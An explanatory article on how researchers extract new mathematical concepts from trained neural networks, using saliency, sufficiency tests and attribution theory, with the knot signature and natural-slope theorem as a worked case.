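# Extracting new mathematical and scientific concepts from trained neural networks

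## What it means to extract a concept from a trained network

Extracting a concept from a trained neural network means learning something new to people by analysing the network, in a form they can check without it. Most users of neural networks want the prediction itself, such as which digit a picture shows or where an aftershock will strike. Researchers who want to extract a concept instead train a network on a scientific or mathematical question, examine what its accuracy depends on, and try to state the regularity in terms a person can use. The best-known cases date from 2021. DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) describes how the AI laboratory's staff and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney found a link between the algebra and the geometry of knots, and proposed a way to compute Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which belong to the mathematical study of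 symmetry.

### A network as a fitted function

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, mostly known as weights. Williamson (2023), in *Is Deep Learning a Useful Tool for the Pure Mathematician?*, builds the simplest kind from two alternating operations. The first multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds constants. The second applies a simple non-linear rule to each number in the result, for instance turning every negative number into zero. A small network of this kind reads

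h = f(A₁(x)),  ŷ = A₂(h)

where x is the list of inputs, A₁ and A₂ are the weighted steps, f is the non-linear rule and ŷ is the prediction. The numbers in h are the hidden activations. The network computes them on the way from input to output, and nobody specifies in advance what they should stand for. If the task is to recognise handwritten digits, x might hold the 784 brightness values of a 28 × 28 image, and ŷ ten probabilities, one per digit. Larger networks stack many such rounds, or layers.

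Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are worthless. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from known answers, and gradient descent changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is like fitting a line to points on a graph, except that the fitted shape has many more dimensions and can bend far more freely.

Printing out a trained network's weights seldom helps to extract a concept from it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that one concept may be spread over many weights and activations, and that a single weight may contribute to many concepts. A network can therefore predict very well without containing an explicit statement of the regularity that makes its predictions good.

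### What held-out accuracy shows

Networks often have enough weights to memorise their training examples, so a high score on those examples proves little. Researchers therefore set some examples aside and measure accuracy on them after training. They compare this held-out accuracy with a baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If the inputs carried no information about the target, no function of them could beat the baseline on new examples except by luck. Accuracy clearly above the baseline is therefore evidence of a relationship between the inputs and the target, even when nobody can say what the relationship is. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind DeepMind's announcement, uses this criterion.

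They add that a network may fail to learn a relationship that exists, so its failure does not show that there is none. Williamson gives the example of parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The rule takes one line to state, but changing any digit reverses the answer, and a plain network trained on a tenth of all ten-digit strings does not reliably get the rest right.

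His second example uses permutations, or reorderings, of 35 numbers. The network has to predict either the set of positions where the next number is smaller, or the same set for the inverse permutation, which undoes the reordering. The input fully determines both sets. A network learned to predict the first with high accuracy within seconds, but struggled to get a single answer right for the second even after much longer training. The gap disappeared when the same permutations were encoded as matrices. A failure to predict may therefore be due to the encoding rather than the mathematics.

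### A worked example: counting the faces of a solid

Davies and colleagues illustrate their method with convex polyhedra, solids that have flat faces and no dents. Suppose someone has a table of many such solids, with four measurements for each: the number of vertices (V), the number of edges (E), the volume and the surface area. The target is the number of faces (F). The hidden rule is Euler's formula:

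F = E − V + 2

A cube has 8 vertices and 12 edges, so it has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. The rule with all four inputs multiplies the number of vertices by −1, the number of edges by 1, and the volume and surface area by 0, then adds 2. Doubling the cube's side multiplies its volume by eight and its surface area by four, but the cube still has six faces.

A researcher who didn't know Euler's formula could train a network on this table and find that it predicts face counts well on held-out solids. Attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input mattered to the output, should then give low scores to volume and surface area. The researcher could confirm this by retraining on vertices and edges alone. Someone would then have to notice that the face count depends only on the difference between those two counts, and prove the formula. Davies and colleagues concede that older methods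 of searching data for conjectures would also find a rule this simple. They see networks as useful for problems where the relationship is non-linear and the inputs are either numerous or complicated objects such as graphs.

The same example shows how much depends on the sample. Suppose every solid in the table had only triangular faces. Each face would then have three edges, each edge would border two faces, and Euler's formula would reduce to F = 2V − 4. A network could predict the face count perfectly from the vertices alone, even on held-out solids, and the researcher might conclude that edges are irrelevant. The rule correctly gives 8 faces for the octahedron, which has 6 vertices, but it gives 12 for the cube, which has 8 vertices and only 6 faces. Davies and colleagues note that what a researcher learns from the network may not hold outside the distribution that supplied the examples,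 and they suggest changing that distribution in later rounds to look for counterexamples.

### Four outcomes that reports run together

Accounts of such work often use the word "discovery" for four different achievements.

| Outcome | What establishes it | In the polyhedron example |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship exists | Held-out accuracy above the baseline | The four measurements predict the face count |
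| Certain inputs matter | Attribution, then retraining on those inputs alone | Vertices and edges suffice |
| A new quantity | A definition that a person proposes and tests on data | Edges minus vertices |
| A theorem or a confirmed law | A proof or, in empirical science, independent measurements | F = E − V + 2 for every convex polyhedron |

None of these guarantees the next. Someone who knows that the numbers of vertices and edges matter may still not know whether to subtract them, divide them or do something more elaborate. A quantity that fits a million cases may still fail on the next one.

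*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a critical review of the DeepMind work, shows how easily readers overlook these distinctions. Davis splits the knot project into eleven steps and finds that two of them used machine learning. Those two steps established that a pattern existed and which inputs it depended on. The mathematicians defined the new quantity and proved the theorem. Yet one headline he collected described an AI that could create "brand new math theorems". Davis is generally sceptical of the work's novelty, but his division of labour matches the one Davies and colleagues describe.

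### Concepts a network holds and concepts it suggests

Researchers use "concept" in two senses. In the first, a network holds a concept, meaning that some pattern in its hidden activations varies with it. In the second, a person forms the concept after a hint from the network, without evidence that anything inside the network corresponds to it.

Chess provides clear examples of concepts that a network holds. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) showed that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that people lack. It defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning information useful for some task, with the irrelevant parts removed, and represents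 each one as a direction in the space of hidden activations. This assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and the paper acknowledges that the method may miss any that are encoded otherwise.

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the network relies on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that the computation uses. Language models, for example, can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter it and test whether the output changes as expected.

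A 2018 earthquake study provides a good example of a suggested concept. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes how scientists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The scientists then compared its forecast maps with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including a standard engineering measure of when a material starts to yield, explained nearly all of the variation in the forecasts. Duede points out that none of the three was an input or output of the network, and he sees no reason to think that the network modelled them explicitly. The knot result is similar in one respect, since attribution there scored only inputs that the mathematicians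 had already named.

This distinction matters for claims about the network, but not for whether the finding is true. Duede relies on an old division in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone comes upon an idea) and the context of justification (what supports it). A theorem is justified by its proof, whatever prompted the conjecture. But someone who says that a network "discovered" a quantity needs evidence from inside the network, which a proof of the theorem does not provide.

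### Three tests for counting a case

A finding counts as an extracted concept if it was new to people, if it came from analysing the model, and if someone checked it without the model.

Neither the polyhedron example nor the human chess concepts in AlphaZero are novel, though the chess concepts are still useful evidence that activations can contain concepts people recognise. Novelty alone is not enough. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players can copy the move, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) observe in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it, so no concept has been extracted so far.

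Analysing the model can mean looking at its activations, scoring its inputs or, as with the aftershocks, studying its outputs in bulk. Hu and colleagues point out that a network may predict well using computations that differ from the process that produced the data, so a mechanism found inside it is only a hypothesis about the world. Researchers have to test that hypothesis with experiments, new datasets or direct measurements. In mathematics, the equivalent is a proof or, failing that, computation over many cases.

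A network with high held-out accuracy still needs this check. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes a hypothetical network that has always been right about whether a graph can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbours match. If it classified all 1,834 graphs in the 1977 computer proof of the four-colour theorem as four-colourable, mathematicians would have strong grounds for believing the theorem but no proof, because nobody could say what procedure the network had followed. The 1977 program also did more work than any person could survey, but its programmers knew exactly what it was doing at each step.

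### Systems that output the result directly

Some systems produce a finished mathematical object or proof that people can verify and use without analysing the network. Williamson describes how the mathematician Adam Wagner trained a network to build graphs edge by edge, repeatedly retraining it on the graphs that came closest to violating a conjecture, until it produced a counterexample with 19 vertices. Duede and Davey discuss FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores what they construct. FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of points in a finite grid, no three of which sum to zero) with 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

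By autumn 2026 this route was producing many results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, many with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Duede and Davey argue that checking a proof with a program whose workings people understand is enough to give mathematical knowledge, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

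That knowledge need not include an idea that people can use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many of the recent AI-written papers as almost impenetrable. It also reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen believes that the code does reflect a solution. By contrast, extraction gives people an idea in their own terms, but they usually have to find the proof themselves.

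### Crisp concepts

Some extracted concepts can be stated much more exactly than others. A concept is crisp if it can be stated exactly enough that different people applying it to the same case, without the model, get the same answer. "Edges minus vertices" is crisp, since everyone who counts correctly gets 4 for a cube. Hewitt and colleagues mention the observation that AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position. This is much less crisp, because two strong players may disagree about whether a given position is better.

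A description can be detailed without being crisp. The complete list of a network's weights specifies its behaviour exactly, but people can apply the list only by running the network. Hewitt and colleagues argue that useful words have a middle level of abstraction. A word for the precise arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little.

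Familiar words can also make a concept look more precise than it is. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because the activation probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Readers who agree on what "sentiment" means may still be wrong about when the activation will be high.

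A precise concept can be part of a false claim. The rule F = 2V − 4 is exact but wrong for the cube. Its exactness makes the error easy to find, since a single cube refutes it and no one has to consult the network. The first conjecture about knots was refuted in the same way, by counterexamples that its own proposers constructed.

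## From a trained network to a conjecture, step by step

Davies and colleagues' procedure starts with a hunch that two kinds of data are linked. The researcher draws a sample and trains a network to predict one kind from the other. If the network's accuracy is better than chance, the researcher scores the inputs, retrains on the highest-scoring ones, guesses a formula, looks for cases that break it, and repeats the process. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats their paper as the pivotal demonstration that deep learning could be broadly useful in mathematical research, and describes later work that follows the same pattern.

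### The question and the sample

Here z is an object under study, such as a solid, a knot or a pair of permutations. X(z) is the set of measurements given to the network, and Y(z) is the quantity it has to predict. In the polyhedron example, X(z) consisted of the numbers of vertices and edges, the volume and the surface area, and Y(z) was the number of faces. At this stage the hypothesis is only that X(z) carries information about Y(z).

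Davies and colleagues assume that nobody yet knows a function from X(z) to Y(z). X(z) must therefore omit some information about z, because otherwise one could reconstruct z and compute Y(z) from it. A convenient target Y(z) also helps. In the knot project, they chose the signature partly because it is an integer and easy to calculate, even for large knots.

The researcher then picks a sampling distribution, written P_Z. Davies and colleagues suggest the first N objects in some natural order or, where possible, a uniform random sample. Later findings hold only for this distribution, as in the example of the solids with triangular faces. Random generation may also produce the same object twice in different forms. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set, the network may have memorized the answer, which can inflate the measured accuracy. To avoid such duplicates,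 Davies and colleagues removed random knots whose computed invariants all matched those of an earlier knot.

### Training and the comparison with chance

The researcher then trains the network and compares its held-out accuracy with the baseline. As the parity and permutation examples showed, a score no better than chance does not rule out a relationship. Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle (2024) point out in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* that a network's errors also depend on its random starting weights and on randomness during training, so a single failed run is even weaker evidence against a relationship.

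Davis rejects "guiding intuition" as a description of what the network contributes, and says that deep learning mainly marks many conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. "False" is too strong, because a failed prediction gives a mathematician a practical reason to look elsewhere but doesn't refute the conjecture. Davis also asks how many ways of presenting the permutation data the team tried, and how many worked. The answer would show how much fruitless effort the network saved.

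### Gradient saliency

Some models need no attribution at all. Gukov and colleagues note that a researcher can read a relation directly from a decision tree, or from symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. With a neural network the researcher has to probe the fitted function instead. Davies and colleagues used gradient saliency, which scores each input by

r_i = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

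where L is the loss, x_i is the i-th input and the sum runs over the N examples in the dataset. An input scores highly if a small change in it would change the loss a lot. The absolute value stops positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling out.

The formula uses the loss, while many other methods use the output. If the loss is the squared error, its derivative is twice the error times the derivative of the output. As a small side effect, examples that the network predicts badly count for more, and a network with no error would give every input a score of zero.

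Scores also depend on units. An output that rises by 1 for every metre rises by only 0.01 for every centimetre. Davies and colleagues rescaled each input before training, subtracting its mean and dividing by its variance. They also retrained the knot network ten times, with new starting weights and a new split of the data, to see how much the scores varied.

Graphs need a different version, because a node in one graph usually has no counterpart in the next, so there is nothing to average. For each graph G, Davies and colleagues kept the nodes whose derivative passed a threshold C:

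S_G = { v in G : |∂L/∂x_v| > C }

Here x_v is the information attached to node v. They set C at the 99th percentile of all scores in the dataset, and found the same pattern for thresholds between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles. They then counted how often each type of edge occurred in these salient subgraphs and compared the counts with those for the whole dataset. In the permutation project, one edge type appeared more often than expected. Results from any single network changed with the random seed, so they relied on totals over ten retrainings.

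### Three other ways to score inputs

Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. It is easy to understand, but somebody has to decide what counts as neutral.

Integrated gradients also needs a reference point, the baseline b, which stands for the absence of the inputs. The method moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

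score_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the total change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one common version is equivalent to multiplying each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input. The proof covers networks that add no constants and whose only non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero.

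### A worked example: a ratio and a copied input

Suppose the hidden rule is y = x₁/x₂ and a network has learned it perfectly. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/x₂ = 1, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is −x₁/x₂² = −2. The methods give quite different scores for this prediction.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output | 1 | −2 |
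| Derivative times input | 2 | −2 |
| Occlusion, replacing either input with 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 2) | 0.69 | 0.81 |

In two of the rows, x₂ gets no credit because it already equals its neutral value. Changing that neutral value from 1 to 2 makes x₂ the more important input. Zero, a common baseline, would not work here because the ratio is undefined when x₂ = 0.

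None of the rows contains the formula, so a person still has to think of dividing. The derivatives 1 and −2 show that both inputs matter and that they push in opposite directions, but the rule y = x₁(2 − x₂) also gives 2 at this point, with the same derivatives. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives over a dataset discards their signs as well.

Now add a third input, x₃, that is an exact copy of x₁. The function

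y = (a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₃)/x₂

fits every example perfectly for any value of a, so the data cannot settle which version the network learns. With a = 0.5, the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₃ are 0.5 each, and x₁ looks half as important as before. With nine copies and an even split, x₁ and each copy would score 0.1, and a researcher who kept only the high scores might throw out the whole group. With a = 3, the derivatives are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₃, so the redundant copy looks as important as x₂.

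### The sufficiency test

The next step is to train a new network on the high-scoring inputs alone. If it matches the first network's held-out accuracy, those inputs are enough to predict that well on that distribution. Davies and colleagues did this with three of the knot measurements and lost almost no accuracy.

The test is valid even if the attribution method is unsound. If a network predicts well from the chosen inputs alone, those inputs are enough, even if a researcher picked them at random. If attribution had missed something essential and none of the chosen inputs could substitute for it, accuracy would fall.

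More than one set of inputs can be sufficient, however. In the ratio example, x₁ and x₂ pass the test, and so do x₃ and x₂. Dropping either x₁ or x₃ alone does not worsen the predictions, so each might seem irrelevant. The predictions get worse only when both are dropped, which shows that at least one of them is needed. Researchers therefore have to remove strongly correlated inputs in groups.

### From variables to a conjecture, and back

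Once the list is short, the mathematician looks for a way to combine the variables. Davies and colleagues say that a good candidate should fit the data, be interesting and plausibly true, and, if possible, suggest a route to a proof. The mathematician can then train a very simple model on the candidate alone. In the knot project, a linear model using only the new quantity, the natural slope, matched the original network. The slope therefore captured all the information about the signature that the network had extracted from the geometry.

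Such a match still depends on the sample. Suppose every example in the ratio problem had x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The wrong rule, x₁(2 − x₂), would then agree with x₁/x₂ to within 1%, and few tests on held-out examples would tell them apart. At x₂ = 2, however, the wrong rule gives zero, while the right one gives x₁/2. A single example from outside the range would therefore help much more than additional data from inside it.

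This is why the procedure returns to P_Z and samples where the conjecture looks weakest. Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the project, says deciding where counterexamples might lie is one of the tasks for which deep learning is most useful. The researchers refuted their own first conjecture about knots this way. Several rounds may be necessary, but each network took no more than several hours to train on a machine with one graphics processor, so repeating the process took little computation.

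### Sanity checks on attribution

Researchers who study attribution have found serious faults in it. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution scores. A method that explains what the network has learned should give very different scores once the learned weights are gone. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training examples, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its scores with those from a network trained on the true labels.

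Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers the researchers randomised. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in an image without any trained model. Integrated gradients fell in between. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

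These experiments show that a method that fails cannot explain what a network learned. A method that passes could still give wrong scores, because passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights or the labels. Whether a method passes may also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. Davies and colleagues used plain gradients, which did well in both studies, but they applied them to measurements and graphs, which neither study tested.

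### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others.

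Suppose a user has only the scores for one example and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near that example. By the theorem, if the scores come from a complete and linear method, no rule for interpreting them can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the example than farther away, which includes neural networks of moderate size.

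The one-input function f(x) = x² − x shows why, with a baseline of 0 and an example at x = 1. Both f(0) and f(1) are zero, so the score must be zero by completeness. Yet the derivative at x = 1 is 1, so the output is rising there. Changing the function away from the example can produce any score without changing how the function behaves near the example.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but on images every method was near chance.

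The theorem does not cover gradient saliency. The paper proves that, for small enough changes to an input, the gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to it. This modest guarantee concerns the output near one example. Davies and colleagues instead averaged the derivative of the loss over a dataset to find out which inputs mattered overall, a practice that has been neither proved reliable nor refuted.

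The paper recommends defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. This can take a lot of computation. In one example, checking ten pixels for a small effect takes about 20,000 evaluations if the check is to detect the effect more than 90% of the time. The sufficiency test follows the same principle, since it tries predicting from certain inputs alone to see whether they are enough.

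### Correlated inputs and disagreeing methods

Correlation is a problem for plain gradients too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs. In the copied-input example, one perfect network uses only x₁ and another uses only x₃. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for the first network and x₃ first for the second, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. The core proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a version checked in Lean. Calling x₁ and x₃ a tie avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, which matters little to someone looking for a formula because either variable will do.

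More subtly, an input unrelated to the target can help the network remove noise from another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network must predict s from x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to s. The network can recover s exactly as x₁ − x₂. The weights are 1 and −1, so both inputs appear equally important, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that the background of a photograph may act as a suppressor when it records the lighting.

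*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that many popular methods give suppressors high scores, so users cannot infer from a high score that an input is associated with the target, let alone that it is a cause. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) goes further and concludes that a method that flags extraneous inputs is poorly suited to scientific discovery. It reports that, on a diabetes dataset altered to make age uncorrelated with the disease, its own method handled age better than SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one example).

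A high score for a suppressor misleads a medical researcher looking for causes of diabetes, but it helps a mathematician looking for a formula, because s = x₁ − x₂ needs x₂. Scoring each input by its own association with the target would remove the suppressor, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that such measures miss inputs that matter only in combination.

Comparing several methods is a natural but limited precaution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Methods may also agree because they share assumptions, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the same standard axioms tend to produce similar scores.

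### How much depends on the attribution

Duede's distinction between discovery and justification offers a reply to all these criticisms, since the proof of the knot theorem doesn't depend on how the mathematicians found it. He adds that they could have done without attribution by training networks on different combinations of inputs and keeping the best. This is realistic with twelve measurements, which give only 220 sets of three, but not with the permutation graphs, the largest of which have 362,880 nodes. Attribution was much harder to replace there, although the proof of the resulting theorem doesn't depend on it either.

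The reply holds for errors that a later step will catch. Retraining shows when the set of inputs is too small, new samples can show that a formula fits only the old ones, and a proof removes any remaining doubt. The reply does not cover relationships that researchers never find because misleading attribution scores led them to look elsewhere. Nobody writes papers about those relationships, so researchers cannot tell from the published successes how often attribution leads in the right direction.

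How hard an output is to check also matters. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues, against Duede, that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists have to judge when an output is reliable enough to guide further work. In mathematics, a mistake in this judgement often wastes little time, because a researcher can test a candidate formula on a million computed examples in an afternoon and discard it if it fails. Where each test needs a new experiment or months of fieldwork, scientists can follow up only a few leads, and a method that often names the wrong variables could use up the whole budget.

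## Knot theory: the signature and the natural slope

The knot project compared a knot's signature, an integer defined algebraically, with the geometry of the space around the knot. The two seemed to have little to do with each other, but Davies and colleagues suspected that the geometry might predict the signature, and trained a network to test this. The work led to a new geometric quantity, the natural slope, and a theorem limiting how far it can be from twice the signature. *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof.

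### Knots and their signatures

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are the same if one can be bent and stretched into the other without passing through itself. The same knot can be drawn in infinitely many ways, so mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that have the same value for every drawing of a given knot.

Every knot is the edge of some two-sided surface, much as a loop of wire can be the edge of a soap film. To compute the signature, one draws a set of independent loops on this surface, pushes a copy of each slightly off it, and counts how often each loop links with each copy. These counts form a matrix V. Adding V to its transpose gives a symmetric matrix, and the signature is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of its negative ones. This number is always even for a knot. For the figure-eight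 knot, which has four crossings, the symmetric matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, so the signature is 0.

The signature σ also carries information about four dimensions. Any surface that extends from the knot into a fourth dimension must have at least |σ|/2 holes.

### The geometry around a knot

The complement of a knot is the space left when the knot is removed. For most knots, the complement has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The exceptions are torus knots, which can lie on the surface of a doughnut, and satellite knots, which wind around inside a tube that follows another knot. A complement has at most one such geometry, so volumes and lengths measured in it are invariants of the knot.

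In this geometry the knot is infinitely far away. The region near it, called the cusp, is a tube that narrows forever. If the tube expands until it touches itself, its surface is a torus with a flat geometry, and cutting the torus along two loops unrolls it into a parallelogram. The sides of the parallelogram are the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and the meridian, which goes once around it.

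Topologists place the parallelogram in the complex plane with the longitude along the positive real axis. The longitudinal translation λ is then a positive number, and the meridional translation μ is a complex number with a positive imaginary part. The three real numbers λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ) therefore describe the parallelogram. It is a rectangle if Re(μ) is zero and leans to one side otherwise.

Mathematicians already had reasons to look for links between geometric and algebraic invariants. The volume conjecture relates a knot's hyperbolic volume to a family of algebraic invariants, and other researchers had trained networks to predict the volume from the simplest member of that family, the Jones polynomial. But nobody had connected the signature with hyperbolic geometry.

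### The experiment

Davies and colleagues built two main datasets using SnapPy, a program that computes the geometry of knot complements. One contained about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, from an existing census, and the other contained about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. Some computations failed. For the injectivity radius, which later became important, the failure rate ranged from 2.8% on smaller knots to 7.8% on larger ones.

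The network had three hidden layers of 300 units each and treated each value of the signature as a separate class. The researchers chose ordinary settings in advance and did not need to tune them. On random knots held out from training, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

Gradient saliency, averaged over ten retrainings, was highest for λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ). These three quantities passed the sufficiency test, so the shape and size of the parallelogram they define captured almost everything the first network had learned about the signature.

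### From three numbers to one

The saliency scores did not show how to combine the three numbers. A plot of the signature against Re(μ), with points coloured by λ, suggested that the signature and Re(μ) have the same sign unless the signature is small relative to the knot's volume. The sign of Re(μ) shows which way the parallelogram leans, so the mathematicians looked for a good measure of the lean.

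Their measure has a simple geometric meaning. Start at a point on the meridian and walk along the torus at right angles to it. The path runs along the knot and eventually returns to the meridian, usually at a different point. By then it has covered one longitude minus some number s of meridians, and s is the natural slope. In symbols, λ − sμ is perpendicular to μ. Dividing by μ turns this into the condition that λ/μ − s has no real part, so

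slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

The slope depends only on the parallelogram's shape, because enlarging the parallelogram multiplies λ and μ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

| Knot | λ | μ | Natural slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight knot | 2√3 ≈ 3.464 | i | 0 | 0 |
| Stevedore knot (6₁) | 3.9279 | 0.7237 + 1.0160i | 1.827 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.7228 | −1.2838 + 0.5145i | −18.606 | −8 |

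The figure-eight knot is the same as its mirror image. Reflection reverses the sign of both the slope and the signature, so both have to be zero, and its parallelogram is a rectangle. The twelve-crossing knot 12a52 differs from its mirror image. Its slope is

27.7228 × (−1.2838) / (1.2838² + 0.5145²) ≈ −18.606

For the knot 12a52, half the natural slope is about −9.3, while the signature is −8. Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives −10, which is off by 2. The same rule gives the right signature for the stevedore knot.

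The linear model that Davies and colleagues fitted to the slope alone reached 78%, the same as the original network.

It is hard to say how much of this required a network. Davies, Juhász and colleagues credit machine learning with revealing the relationship between the signature and Re(μ), but they also write that these two quantities had the strongest and most surprising correlation in their initial scatter plots. The network's clearest contribution was evidence that λ and Im(μ) provide most of the information about the signature that Re(μ) lacks, and that the other measurements add little. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. The finding was new either way, and Gukov and colleagues report that the resulting theorem surprised some topologists.

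### How the first conjectures failed

The mathematicians first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume of the complement. Several large datasets from different distributions supported this. The researchers then generated 35,870 knots by joining up the ends of braids with four, five or six strands, choosing patterns in which neighbouring strands cross three to ten times in a row. They designed these knots to break the conjecture, and some did.

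Davies, Juhász and colleagues also prove that the conjecture is false. They take a suitable hyperbolic knot with three strands running side by side in the same direction, and give those strands q full twists. As q grows, the slope is approximately −9q and twice the signature is approximately −8q, each with bounded error, so the gap between them grows like q. The volume stays bounded, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ makes the conjecture true for every q.

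A second conjecture, which came from the plot, was that the signature and Re(μ) always have the same sign when the signature is larger in absolute value than the square root of the volume. It failed in a similar way. The counterexample has 17q full twists on a pair of strands and −8q on a group of three. These contribute about −68q and 72q to the slope, which add up to 4q, and about −34q and 32q to the signature, which add up to −2q. For large q, the slope and signature therefore have opposite signs.

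Such heavily twisted knots are rare in random samples, which might never have exposed either mistake.

### The theorem

The repaired statement uses the injectivity radius, which had also received one of the higher saliency scores. At any point in the complement, one can grow a ball until it runs into itself. The injectivity radius inj(K) is the radius of the smallest such ball outside the maximal cusp. Adding many twists creates a very short closed path in the complement, and balls centred on that path soon collide with themselves. The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

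|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)/inj(K)³

In the twisted families, the right-hand side can now grow with the gap. For typical knots, the injectivity radius loosens the bound only slightly, because it tends not to be very small even when the volume is large.

The computed knots show that c must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough.

A refined theorem gives a bound that does not depend on the injectivity radius. It corrects half the slope with a term for each short closed path that links the knot an odd number of times, and the corrected value differs from the signature by at most a constant times the volume. The twisted knots show why only odd numbers matter. Twisting two parallel strands changes the slope and twice the signature at the same rate, −4 per twist, while twisting three changes the slope at a rate of −9 per twist and twice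 the signature at −8.

For typical knots, the researchers conjecture a stronger bound of b·√vol(K) + c on the gap, for some constants b and c, which holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of crossings grows. This is closer to the network's results on its random sample, but they do not prove it in their paper.

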